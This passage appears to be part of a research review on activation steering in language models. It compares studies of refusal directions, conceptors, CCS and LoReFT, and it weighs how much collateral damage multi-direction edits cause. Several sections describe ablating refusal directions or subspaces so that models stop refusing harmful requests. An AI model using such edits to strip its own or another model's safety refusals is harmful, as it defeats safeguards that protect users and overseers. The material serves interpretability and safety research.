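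Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal, but the test supports a narrower conclusion. If ablating r stops a refusal while v is still present to the same degree, v alone was not enough to cause the refusal. If ablating v also stops it, both must contribute. The model that refuses when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1 behaves this way. Its two coordinates can come from separate computations, and if both are a small part of the activation's length, ablating one barely changes the other's cosine similarity with the activation. But ablating the single direction (1, 1) removes the whole sum. Independence therefore doesn't rule out a later layer combining the two signals into one.

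### Ablating the independent directions together

The most direct way to test whether several directions must be edited together is to ablate them together. Wollschläger and colleagues did this in Gemma 2 2B, ablating the first k independent directions at once. The effect on refusal increased with k, exceeded that of ablating the difference of means at k = 4, and then levelled off. Ablating several differences of means from different layers worked no better than ablating one.

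So the independent directions add something that extra estimates of the same difference don't. But the experiment doesn't show that four directions are necessary. One difference of means did as well as roughly three independent directions, partly because the training excluded anything that interacted with the difference of means, which pushed the search towards weaker directions. The comparison with other layers is also a limited control for the number of dimensions removed. If the differences of means from neighbouring layers are similar, ablating several of them removes little more than ablating one. Ablating random directions along with the difference of means would be a better control.

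Wollschläger and colleagues also note that their search may have missed mechanisms that lead to other kinds of response, because they trained all the directions to produce the same target responses. They had generated those responses by steering with the difference of means.

### Steering dimensionality

Wang and colleagues turn the question into a definition. The steering dimensionality of a behaviour is the smallest number of directions, t, that can reliably induce and suppress it. If S(k) is the score with k directions, counting only coherent responses as successes, they expect two properties:

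- S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, so control improves until the subspace is large enough.
- S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t, so further directions add almost nothing.

Both properties must hold for shifts and for ablations. But only ablation can show that a behaviour needs more than one dimension, because adding k fixed vectors is the same as adding their sum, which is a single vector.

Wang and colleagues applied the definition to two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Safety refusal is the refusal of harmful requests. Instructed refusal occurs when the prompt tells the model to refuse everything, so that it declines even to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. For safety refusal, they contrasted harmful with harmless prompts. For instructed refusal, they took 200 harmless questions and contrasted a response that refuses each question with one that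 answers it. They built subspaces with k = 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions by k-means, PCA and SVD, and tested ablation in four situations with 50 prompts each:

1. Harmful requests alone.
2. Harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests.
3. Harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything.
4. Harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything.

One dimension was enough for safety refusal in both models. A single direction suppressed refusal in the first two situations, and a single vector induced refusal almost as well as a larger subspace. All three methods found effective directions in Qwen, but only k-means and SVD did in Llama. PCA may have failed there because subtracting the mean can remove the direction that all the pairs share.

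Five dimensions were not enough to control instructed refusal in either Llama or Qwen. In Llama, k-means scores stopped improving after three directions, but ablation remained ineffective in all four situations. In Qwen, ablation changed refusal but also made many responses incoherent. The safety subspace did little to suppress instructed refusal in either model.

For safety refusal in Qwen, too, ablation was starting to make the text incoherent at k = 3 and k = 5 directions, so Wang and colleagues mark those results as unreliable. The evidence that ablation stops improving after one direction therefore comes mainly from k = 2. They suspect that the larger subspaces overlap with general abilities. Resetting the coordinates to zero instead of to a class mean may also contribute to the incoherence.

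The result for instructed refusal shows that these subspaces failed, but not that every five-dimensional subspace would. Three features of the experiment could explain the failure:

- Wang and colleagues recorded the activations after the model had read a complete response. The directions may therefore describe text that contains a refusal, instead of the decision to refuse.
- The instruction to refuse stays in the prompt, so the model can still follow it through whatever represents instructions in general.
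- They ablated only in the middle third of the layers, and later layers could restore what the edit removed.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism behind the difference is unknown, that they tested only two models, and that other behaviours may follow different patterns.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm or an instruction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate direction for each of eleven categories of prompt by contrasting 32 prompts that call for refusal with 32 harmless ones. Some categories covered requests for hate speech or help with a crime. Others covered prompts that assumed the model had a body, asked for something beyond its abilities, or left out information it needed. One category held harmless prompts that look dangerous.

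In Gemma 2 9B, refusal directions from different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions estimated from different prompts in the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories. Directions for harmful content were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or missing information.

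Joad and colleagues then added each direction in turn and measured how often the model refused prompts that it should refuse and harmless prompts that it shouldn't. They describe the trade-off as nearly identical across directions, as if each one controlled the same thing. On Gemma, there was little room for a difference to appear. At the weakest strength tested, all eleven directions already made the model refuse 89% to 97% of the prompts it should refuse and 20% to 29% of the harmless ones. At the highest strength, the model refused nearly every prompt. The directions did differ at strengths in between. At a strength of 60, the directions for the four categories unrelated to safety made the model refuse 47% to 71% of harmless prompts, compared with 96% to 100% for the other seven.

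The choice of direction also affected the wording of the refusal. In Gemma, the direction from the category that treats the model as human led it to cite its own limitations in all 25 test responses, and the direction from the missing-information category usually led it to say that it didn't understand. The effect was less consistent in other models. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, the direction from the human category most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

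Ablating a direction estimated from harmful prompts nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the refusal rate in the four categories unrelated to safety stayed at roughly 30% to 50%. In a second test, on refused prompts pooled from all eleven categories, ablating the same direction reversed at most 14% of refusals, which is hard to reconcile with its strong effect in the first test. Ablating one direction estimated from a mixture of all the categories reversed a large majority of the refusals in all three models.

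Refusal directions can differ between categories while one direction remains broadly effective, if the category directions share a component. Suppose the direction for category i is rᵢ = s + eᵢ, where s is common to all categories and the eᵢ are perpendicular to s and to one another. If s and the eᵢ all have length 1, any two category directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is in the observed range, and each has a similarity of 0.71 with s. Averaging all eleven directions keeps s but shrinks the category-specific part to a length of 1/√11 ≈ 0.30, so the average has a similarity of 0.96 with s.

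Joad and colleagues found evidence for such a common component with sparse autoencoders. For each of eleven categories, they listed the 1,000 entries in the autoencoder's dictionary whose activity best separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 entries were on all eleven lists. Some of this overlap may come from the design, because ten of the categories took their harmless prompts from the same collection. Anything unusual about that collection would appear in all ten contrasts and raise the cosine similarities between their directions.

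### Recognising harm and refusing

Models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so contrasting the two can mix harmfulness with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated these concepts in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by including harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. They compared activations at two positions in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 chat models. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the last token before the response, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

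Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the best refusal rate was 94% for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

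The researchers distinguished the two directions with a reversed answer format. After each request, they asked the model whether it could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, moving the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while moving them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, reversing the harmfulness direction produced "No", but reversing the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction therefore affects how the model classifies the request, whereas the refusal direction seems to act closer to the words of the response.

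Counting refusal directions is complicated because a direction can cause refusal by representing either the decision to refuse or something that leads to that decision. Two directions that both induce refusal may therefore be two steps in one process rather than two separate ways to refuse. Fine-tuning can affect these steps differently. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, its activations at the instruction token still represented those requests as harmful. The researchers propose using this signal to detect unsafe requests even when the model fails to refuse them.

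### Which disagreements are about definitions

The five works differ both in what they call refusal and in what they count.

| Work | Kind of refusal | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Harmful requests | Whether one effective direction exists | It does in all 13 models |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | Harmful requests | Directions that each work alone, and directions that don't affect one another | Cones of up to five dimensions, and several independent directions |
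| Wang and colleagues | Harmful requests, and instructed refusal | The smallest subspace that gives full control | One for harmful requests, none found up to five for instructed refusal |
| Joad and colleagues | Eleven categories | Whether the categories have the same direction | Different directions with a common component |
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmful requests | Whether judging harm and refusing have the same direction | Separate directions |

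Wollschläger and colleagues present their cones as evidence against the view that a single direction controls refusal. The cones show that the direction is not unique, but they also support the claim that one direction is enough, since each successful direction in a cone controls refusal on its own. Wang and colleagues accept both points, and report that several distinct directions control safety refusal about equally well.

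Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions are similar across categories of risk, while Joad and colleagues found that they differ. Much of this disagreement comes from which categories they compared. Zhao and colleagues compared types of harm, whereas Joad and colleagues included refusals unrelated to harm, and found that the safety directions lay closer together than the rest.

Experiments disagree on whether several directions control refusal better than one. For harmful requests, Wang and colleagues found that control hardly improves beyond one direction, while Wollschläger and colleagues found that four independent directions together do better than the difference of means. The experiments used different models and different ways of finding directions, and the difference of means may not be the best single direction. To settle the question, one would train the best single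 direction and the best rank-k subspace in the same model, with the same limit on changes to harmless outputs, and add random directions to the single one to control for the number of dimensions removed.

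## Do several directions steer persona, style and truthfulness better than one?

Methods that compute several directions usually steer personality, emotion, topic and truthfulness better than a plain difference of means. Some of these methods still add only a single vector and use a subspace to clean it first. Others rescale the activation along many directions, or train an edit that selects several coordinates for each input.

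### Filtering one vector through a subspace

Xenos and colleagues call their method for this Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS). It needs example texts for several concepts and has five steps:

1. Average the activations for each concept c to get its mean μ_c, and average these means to get the grand mean μ_G. The displacement of a concept is δ_c = μ_c − μ_G.
2. For each concept, compute the scatter matrix S_c, which is the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over its activations.
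3. For the target concept t, subtract the average scatter S̄ of the other concepts, multiplied by a weight r. This gives A = S_t − rS̄.
4. Find the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues and make them the columns of V. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor.
5. Steer with v = VVᵀδ_t.

Step 4 finds the k-dimensional subspace that maximises tr(VᵀAV), the mean squared length of the target's activations inside the subspace minus r times the same quantity for the other concepts. Because A is symmetric, its eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues span this subspace, and the maximum is the sum of those eigenvalues. The method therefore finds an exact solution without gradient descent. Each concept's scatter matrix equals its covariance matrix plus δ_cδ_cᵀ, so the objective penalises directions along which other concepts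 vary or have means far from zero.

Suppose the first coordinate carries the concept and the second carries the topic. The target's displacement is (2, 3), because most of its examples come from one topic, and its activations have variance 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The other concepts have an average scatter of 1 and 16 along the two axes. Filtering with k = 1 gives the following vectors.

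| Weight r | Steering vector | Topic per unit of concept |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | (2, 3) | 1.50 |
| 0 | (1.69, 3.16) | 1.87 |
| 1 | (2.80, 1.61) | 0.57 |
| 3 | (2.41, 0.38) | 0.16 |

At r = 0 the filter makes the problem worse, because the target's activations are largest along the topic axis. Comparing them with the other concepts' activations shows that the topic isn't specific to the target.

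The rank k has an unusual role here. It controls how much the filter removes, while the model still receives one added vector. A small k removes the most, and at k = d the filter does nothing because VVᵀ is the identity matrix.

The researchers also tested the filter on the topic-skewed dataset described earlier. Skewing the topics lowered the unfiltered vector's steering score by 46% and the filtered vector's by 12%, to 0.543. Removing the known topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.583. The filter came close to this without any topic labels, and its vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the topic direction.

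Xenos and colleagues then compared CCS with six other steering methods in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on four benchmarks. The TruthfulQA score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model that always declines to answer scores zero. AxBench tests whether the model can bring a concept, such as fishing, into answers to unrelated requests, and is scored from 0 to 2. The other two benchmarks measure personality traits and emotions on a scale from 0 to 100. CCS scored highest among the steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. These are the results for Gemma.

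| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| CCS, k = 32 and r = 1 throughout | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| CCS, tuned for each concept | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

The filter accounts for only part of this advantage. CCS measures the target's displacement from the average of all concepts (the grand mean), whereas the usual difference of means uses one contrasting class. On AxBench, the full method beat the difference of means by 0.36 to 0.47 points, depending on the model. Removing the filter but keeping the grand mean lowered the score by 0.17 to 0.19 points. About half or more of the gain therefore came from the better reference point, which doesn't involve a subspace.

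The choice of k mattered little once r was tuned. With k fixed at 32, tuning r for each concept raised the AxBench score from 0.61 to 0.75 in Llama and from 0.70 to 0.82 in Gemma. Tuning k as well added only 0.03 and 0.02. The selected rank k also varied between models for the same concept. For words related to fishing, cross-validation chose 16 in Llama and Qwen and 1 in Gemma. For the personality trait of openness, it chose 32 in Llama and 1 in Qwen and Gemma. The selected rank reflects how much filtering a dataset needed, so it is a poor estimate of how many dimensions a concept has.

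Some of CCS's lead also depends on how much loss of quality one accepts. Without any quality requirement, CCS raised the AxBench score by 404% over the unsteered models, compared with 143% for the difference of means. When Xenos and colleagues counted only settings whose fluency and relevance both reached 1.6 out of 2, 11 of the 50 concepts remained, and the gains fell to 91% for CCS and 48% for the difference of means. For every method, they chose the steering strength on the same prompts that they scored, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

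The cleaner vector from CCS helped most in long conversations. In 20-turn dialogues with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the target concept fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with the difference of means. The difference-of-means dialogues ended in repetitive loops. The experiment covered only five concepts and 30 conversations per method.

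*SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activation as a long list of features, z, and keeps the 128 that best separate two classes, such as positive and negative text. Fifty linear classifiers then narrow this set further. The method trains a vector v that changes only the remaining features, and decodes z + v back into an activation. Sparse autoencoders usually have a linear decoder, so adding a fixed v changes the decoded activation by the same vector every time, however many features v changes.

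Part of the training objective pulls z′ = z + v towards the mean of the target class and away from the mean of the other:

‖z′ − μ⁺‖² − ‖z′ − μ⁻‖² = −2z′ᵀ(μ⁺ − μ⁻) + constant

Lowering this expression pushes v along the difference of means, whatever the input. Any improvement over that difference must come from the choice of features, a penalty for disfluent text or a second penalty that keeps v sparse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vector succeeded on 63.2% of sentiment prompts and 60.5% of political prompts, compared with 45.6% and 43.7% for the difference of means. The gap was smaller on the third task, which moved the model from factual to false statements, at 34.1% against 28.7%. The added vector is still a single direction, so these gains again come from filtering and training.

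### Conceptors: rescaling many directions

A conceptor changes the activation itself instead of cleaning a vector. Herbert Jaeger developed conceptors to control recurrent networks, and Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, applied them to language models. Let M be the average of hhᵀ over example activations for a concept. The conceptor is

C = M(M + κI)⁻¹

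where κ is one over the square of a setting called the aperture. The edit is then h′ = βCh, where β is a strength.

To see what C does, take an eigenvector of M and let σ be its eigenvalue. This σ is the mean square of the examples' coordinate along that direction, which equals the variance if the coordinate averages zero. The conceptor multiplies the coordinate by

γ = σ / (σ + κ)

With κ = 1, a conceptor scales directions with σ = 99, 1 and 0.01 by factors of 0.99, 0.5 and about 0.01. An ordinary projector scales each direction by either 1 or 0, so a conceptor is a soft projector that needs no fixed rank. Raising the aperture lowers κ and keeps more directions.

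Unlike ablation, a conceptor keeps the directions in which the concept's examples are large and shrinks the rest. This can discard much of the activation's information about the prompt. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests a gentler version, h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh. It multiplies the coordinate along each direction by 1 − β(1 − γ), so it partly removes each direction, by a different amount. At β = 0.6, the three factors in the example become 0.99, 0.70 and 0.41.

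Both versions only rescale coordinates along the eigenvectors of M, so unlike a shift, they can't reverse a coordinate's sign or make a zero coordinate nonzero.

### What conceptors gain over an added vector

Postmus and Abreu tested conceptors on simple word tasks, not on persona or style. In each test, the model is given a word followed by a colon, such as "old:", and should complete it according to one rule, for instance with the antonym. To build the edit, they ran 100 prompts, each with worked examples of the rule, and recorded the activation at the last token. The added vector was the average of these activations. In a second version, they subtracted the average activation on ordinary text from this vector and centred the conceptor in the same way. The table gives the accuracy in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, at the best layer and settings.

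| Task | Added vector | Centred vector | Conceptor | Centred conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Capitalising a word | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |

Centring doubled the vector's accuracy on capitals, so a large part of the gap in the first comparison came from a poorly chosen vector. The conceptor still did clearly better on four of the five tasks. But it differs from the vector both in acting on many directions and in having a displacement that depends on the activation. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences because it doesn't include an activation-dependent edit along a single direction. It also scores only the first token of the answer, and Postmus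 and Abreu leave the effect on general abilities to later work.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues studied sentiment, political leaning and depressive language in two Gemma 2 models. They built each conceptor from 100 pairs of sentences and pooled both sides of the concept, for example positive and negative sentiment. The ten leading directions of the resulting subspace contained at least 95% of the squared length of the ordinary steering vector, which is the difference between the positive and negative means. Ten directions from either side alone contained about 10%.

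A conceptor can't necessarily achieve every effect that an added vector can, although the paper infers that it can. A subspace may contain a direction without the edit being able to shift activations along it. If positive sentiment lies along an eigenvector of M, the conceptor can strengthen or weaken whichever sentiment is present but can't turn one into the other.

Their own sentiment test on Gemma-2-2B shows the difference. Each figure is the share of prompts on which steering had the intended effect, making the text more positive than the unsteered text on positive prompts and more negative on negative prompts.

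| Edit | Positive prompts | Negative prompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector towards positive | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Vector towards negative | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The task is to strengthen a prompt's existing sentiment, which requires moving activations in opposite directions for positive and negative prompts. Adding a fixed vector can't do both, but an edit along a single direction can if it depends on the input, for example by doubling each activation's distance from the midpoint between the classes. The result is therefore evidence for input-dependent edits, but not necessarily for edits with many dimensions.

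For the main comparison, they added vectors for sentiment or politics in general, without favouring one side. The results below are for 500 new prompts, and a share of 0.50 means that steering wins as often as it loses.

| Concept | Model | Conceptor | Mean of all examples | Mean minus neutral mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
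| Political leaning | Gemma-2-2B | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Political leaning | Gemma-2-9B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Depressive language | Gemma-2-2B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Depressive language | Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With 500 prompts, the standard error of a share near one half is about 0.022. The advantage for sentiment is much larger than this, and so is the one for politics in the larger model. The other three conceptor results are 0.53, 0.54 and 0.57, and the added vectors are only 0.02 below the 0.57 result.

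Only the gentler version of the conceptor was more stable than both added vectors. The researchers called a setting degenerate when the steered text was on average more than twice as long as the unsteered text, usually because the model repeated itself. This happened in 13% of settings for the gentler conceptor and 38% for the stronger one, the full replacement h′ = βCh, which had the higher median success of the two. Among the added vectors, it happened in 58% of settings for the mean of all examples and 30% for the mean minus the neutral mean.

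We can't tell from these results how many directions sentiment needs. A conceptor's effective number of directions is the sum of its factors γ. At an aperture of 10, this sum was between 196 and 199 for every concept in the two Gemma models. The theoretical maximum was 200, the number of training sentences, so the figure mostly reflects the size of the dataset. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that the conceptor and the added vectors performed similarly at layers where one direction explained most of the variation. This fits the view that extra directions matter only when the activations vary along them, but layers also differ in other ways.

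### Steering towards two attributes at once

One can give a model two attributes, such as cheerfulness and brevity, by adding two steering vectors. At fixed strengths, this is the same as adding a single vector, their sum. If the vectors overlap, adding either one also moves the activation along the other. Suppose that v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and that we want to raise the activation's coordinate along each by 1. Adding both vectors shifts the activation by (1.6, 0.8), which raises both coordinates by 1.6. Scaling each vector by 0.625 gives a shift of (1, 0.5), which raises both by 1.

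The same method can raise one attribute without changing the other. Adding 1.5625v₁ − 0.9375v₂ = (1, −0.75) raises the coordinate along v₁ by 1 and leaves the coordinate along v₂ unchanged. The model's behaviour may still change on both attributes, since later layers can mix the two.

For conceptors, NOT replaces C with I − C, and AND combines C₁ and C₂ into (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹. OR adds their matrices M and computes a conceptor from the sum. If two conceptors have the same eigenvectors, these rules act on the factors one direction at a time, and AND turns factors a and b into ab / (a + b − ab).

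| Factor in the first conceptor | Factor in the second | AND | First AND NOT second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

AND keeps the directions that both concepts use, so it doesn't necessarily produce both attributes. If two concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces, AND keeps almost nothing, even though adding their vectors would work well.

Postmus and Abreu tried AND on combined word tasks, such as giving the French antonym of an English word. AND beat the average of the two steering vectors on all three combinations, and on one it also beat a vector computed directly from examples of the combined task. The natural best-case comparison for AND is a conceptor computed directly from such examples, which beat the directly computed vector on all three.

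Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured how well the rules separate related attitudes in Gemma-2-2B. For each pair of concepts, they wrote 300 questions with four possible answers: one reflecting both concepts, one for each concept alone, and one neutral. For abortion and LGBTQ rights, whose subspaces overlap considerably, AND raised the probability of the answer reflecting both from 0.29 to 0.34. The rule "abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of the abortion-only answer from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only answer from 0.31 to 0.22.

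For politics and sentiment, which overlap little, AND raised the probability of the combined answer from 0.26 to 0.32, but the model didn't choose that answer any more often. Taking sentiment and suppressing politics worked better, raising the probability of the sentiment-only answer from 0.27 to 0.33, compared with 0.28 for the sentiment conceptor alone. The researchers didn't run the same questions with two added vectors, so the test shows that conceptors can separate concepts but doesn't show whether they do so better than a corrected vector would.

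### LoReFT: training several coordinates

Training removes the need to guess what the new coordinates should be. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, freeze the language model and train only small edits to its activations. Their main method, Low-rank Linear Subspace ReFT (LoReFT), computes

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R has k perpendicular rows of length 1, so R = Vᵀ in the notation of the earlier sections. W is a matrix with k rows, and b is a list of k numbers. The term −RᵀRh ablates the subspace, and Rᵀ(Wh + b) sets new coordinates in it. LoReFT is therefore a clamp whose target, Wh + b, depends on the input. Several edits from earlier sections are special cases of LoReFT.

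| Choice of W and b | Resulting edit |
|---|---|
| W = R | Shift by Rᵀb |
| W = 0 | Clamp to b |
| W = 0 and b = 0 | Ablation |
| W = (1 − λ)R and b = 0 | Partial removal |

The edit can also depend, through W, on parts of the activation outside the edited subspace. For example, in two dimensions with k = 1, R = (1, 0), W = (0, 1) and b = 0, the edit copies the second coordinate into the first, so (3, 5) becomes (5, 5) and (3, −2) becomes (−2, −2). The first coordinate changes by 2 in one case and by −5 in the other, although it was 3 in both. Even at rank 1, LoReFT can make edits that neither a steering vector nor an ablation can. LoReFT scoring higher than a steering vector therefore doesn't show that the behaviour needs several directions.

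Wu and colleagues trained R, W and b to raise the probability of the correct output, and edited only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt. They trained Llama-2 7B to follow instructions and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model. LoReFT won 85.6% of comparisons, against 81.5% for LoRA (which trains low-rank changes to the weights) and 80.9% for training all the weights. Halving LoReFT's rank lowered its score to 84.1%, still above both. The scores are averages of two training runs, so the difference between the two ranks may partly be noise.

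In LLaMA-7B, the method averaged 80.2% on eight commonsense tests, against 74.7% for LoRA, but 42.6% on four arithmetic tests, against LoRA's 46.9%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the edit's effect fades over long solutions because it acts only on the prompt. A steering vector applied to every generated token doesn't have this weakness.

These tasks measure how well a small edit can replace ordinary fine-tuning, and they don't include a steering vector built from contrasting examples for comparison. They show that a trained low-rank edit is powerful, but not how much of that power is needed to steer persona or style. In a model with hidden size d = 4,096, a rank-4 LoReFT edit has 32,772 trainable parameters, compared with 4,096 for a steering vector. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) notes that earlier work often found rank 4 or above sufficient, and treats rank-4 LoReFT as a competitive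 baseline on AxBench.

### Training at rank one, and prompting

A fairer test of whether more directions help would also train the edit at rank 1. Wu, Arora and colleagues did this in the 2025 paper that introduced AxBench, using a rank-one method named ReFT-r1. It scored well above the difference of means. Both edits act along a single direction, so training explains the gain. Prompting still steered better overall. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) later trained edits on preferences between responses and narrowed the gap with prompting.

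Prompting still beats closed-form vectors on AxBench. In the comparison by Xenos and colleagues, a short instruction in the prompt scored 0.97 in Llama and 1.03 in Gemma, compared with 0.78 and 0.84 for CCS. CCS did better than the instruction on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. The instruction may do better on AxBench because most of the benchmark's concepts are topics, which an instruction can simply name. The instruction was a single fixed sentence that asked the model to focus on the concept, so a more careful prompt might have closed some of the gaps on the other benchmarks.

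Training also helped with a single direction in Wollschläger and colleagues' refusal experiments. Comparing a trained subspace with an untrained vector therefore mixes the effect of using more directions with the effect of the fitting method.

### Can a trained subspace exploit directions the model doesn't use?

LoReFT grew out of a method for finding where a model stores a concept. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy the coordinates in some subspace from one activation, s, into the other, h, and check whether the answer changes. The edit is h′ = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh), where the rows of R span the subspace. Researchers can train R to make the answer change as often as possible and then conclude that the subspace holds the concept.

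In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that this conclusion can be an illusion. Suppose, for example, that the first coordinate is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is 0 for both animals, yet later layers would respond strongly if it changed. The model normally tells cats from dogs in some other way.

Copying the coordinate along (0.707, 0.707) from a cat's activation, (1, 0), into a dog's, (−1, 0), changes that coordinate from −0.707 to 0.707. This adds 1.414 times the direction to the dog's activation and gives (0, 1). The model's answer changes because the second coordinate is now 1. Copying the cat's whole activation would have given (1, 0) and left the answer unchanged. The edit works because its direction combines the first coordinate, which differs between cats and dogs but which the model ignores, with the dormant second coordinate, which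 affects the answer. The model itself doesn't connect the two.

Training that rewards only a changed answer does not penalize such a direction. Two checks can expose it in this example. The first is whether copying the whole activation has at least as much effect as the edit along that direction. The second is whether the model produces the edited coordinate values by itself, since the second coordinate is never 1 in normal use.

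In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can also include intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the subspaces were trained and evaluated. The reply defends the search for subspaces, but each subspace still needs to be checked, since the example above follows from the algebra alone.

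For steering, the dispute affects what a successful edit proves more than whether the edit works. Wu and colleagues write in *ReFT* that the method's power may come from creating new causal pathways or from changing the strength of existing ones. An edit that creates a new pathway can still produce the desired persona or style, but its rank may differ from the number of directions the model uses to represent the behaviour. An added vector can also act through directions the model rarely uses, but a difference of means at least comes from differences between natural activations. A trained subspace can use any direction that lowers its loss, so the unedited model's activations are a weaker guide to what else the edit will change.

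## How much more collateral damage do multi-direction edits do, and why?

In one direct comparison by Sharma and colleagues, ablating two directions instead of one doubled the effect on the intended kind of refusal and tripled the effect on other kinds. A third direction increased only the side effects. They tested one model at one layer and did not match the strength of the edits, so the comparison shows that extra directions can do more damage, but not how much they do in general. Other experiments suggest that the choice of directions matters more than their number, and that even one direction can do substantial damage.

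### One, two or three directions

Sharma and colleagues studied five categories of requests: harmful acts, copyrighted material, sexual content, deception and violations of platform policy. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote 100 requests for each category, and every request appeared in three prompts. The first told the model to comply, the second told it to follow safety policies strictly, and the third, used only for measurement, told it to answer according to safety policies. All three asked the model to begin its answer with REFUSE or COMPLY.

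For each request in a category, the researchers took the difference between the last-token activations on the strict and the compliant prompt. They centred these differences and used the k leading principal components as the category's subspace. They then ablated the subspace at one layer and measured how much the log-probability margin between REFUSE and COMPLY changed on held-out requests from all five categories. The table gives the average absolute change at the eighth layer from the output of Gemma-2-9B.

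| Rank | Target effect | Collateral effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

Selectivity is highest at rank 1, but the researchers use rank 2 in the rest of the paper because the rank-1 edit changed the target category too little. The second direction added 2.2 to the target effect and 2.6 to the collateral effect. The third added 1.3 to the collateral effect and nothing to the target effect.

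*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a different edit. Steering a model towards some other behaviour can weaken its refusal of harmful requests, so the method removes the refusal component from the steering vector before adding it. Removing one dimension preserved the vector's intended effect best. Removing four or eight also removed parts of the vector needed for that effect, without a proportional gain in safety.

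The rank-1 edit in Gemma may have been weak because it used the first principal component of centred differences. The usual difference of means might have had a larger target effect, but the researchers didn't test it.

The edits also differed in strength, and effects don't grow in proportion to strength. In a separate test with the subspace for deception in Gemma, halving the strength of the rank-2 ablation cut its target effect from 3.26 to 0.76. So although doubling the rank-1 effects gives a target effect of 4.2 and a collateral effect of 2.4, compared with 4.3 and 3.8 for rank 2, an actual rank-1 edit at double the strength might have different effects.

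That test varied the strength of both edits, so they can be compared at similar target effects. In this table, the collateral effect is the largest change in any other category, not the average.

| Model | Edit | Strength | Target effect | Largest collateral effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Rank 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Rank 2 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | Rank 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
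| Llama-3-8B | Rank 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

In both models, the weakened rank-2 edit changed the target more than the full rank-1 edit did, and its largest effect on any other category was smaller. The averages suggest the opposite. However, the test covers only one category, and the rank-1 edit hardly changed the model.

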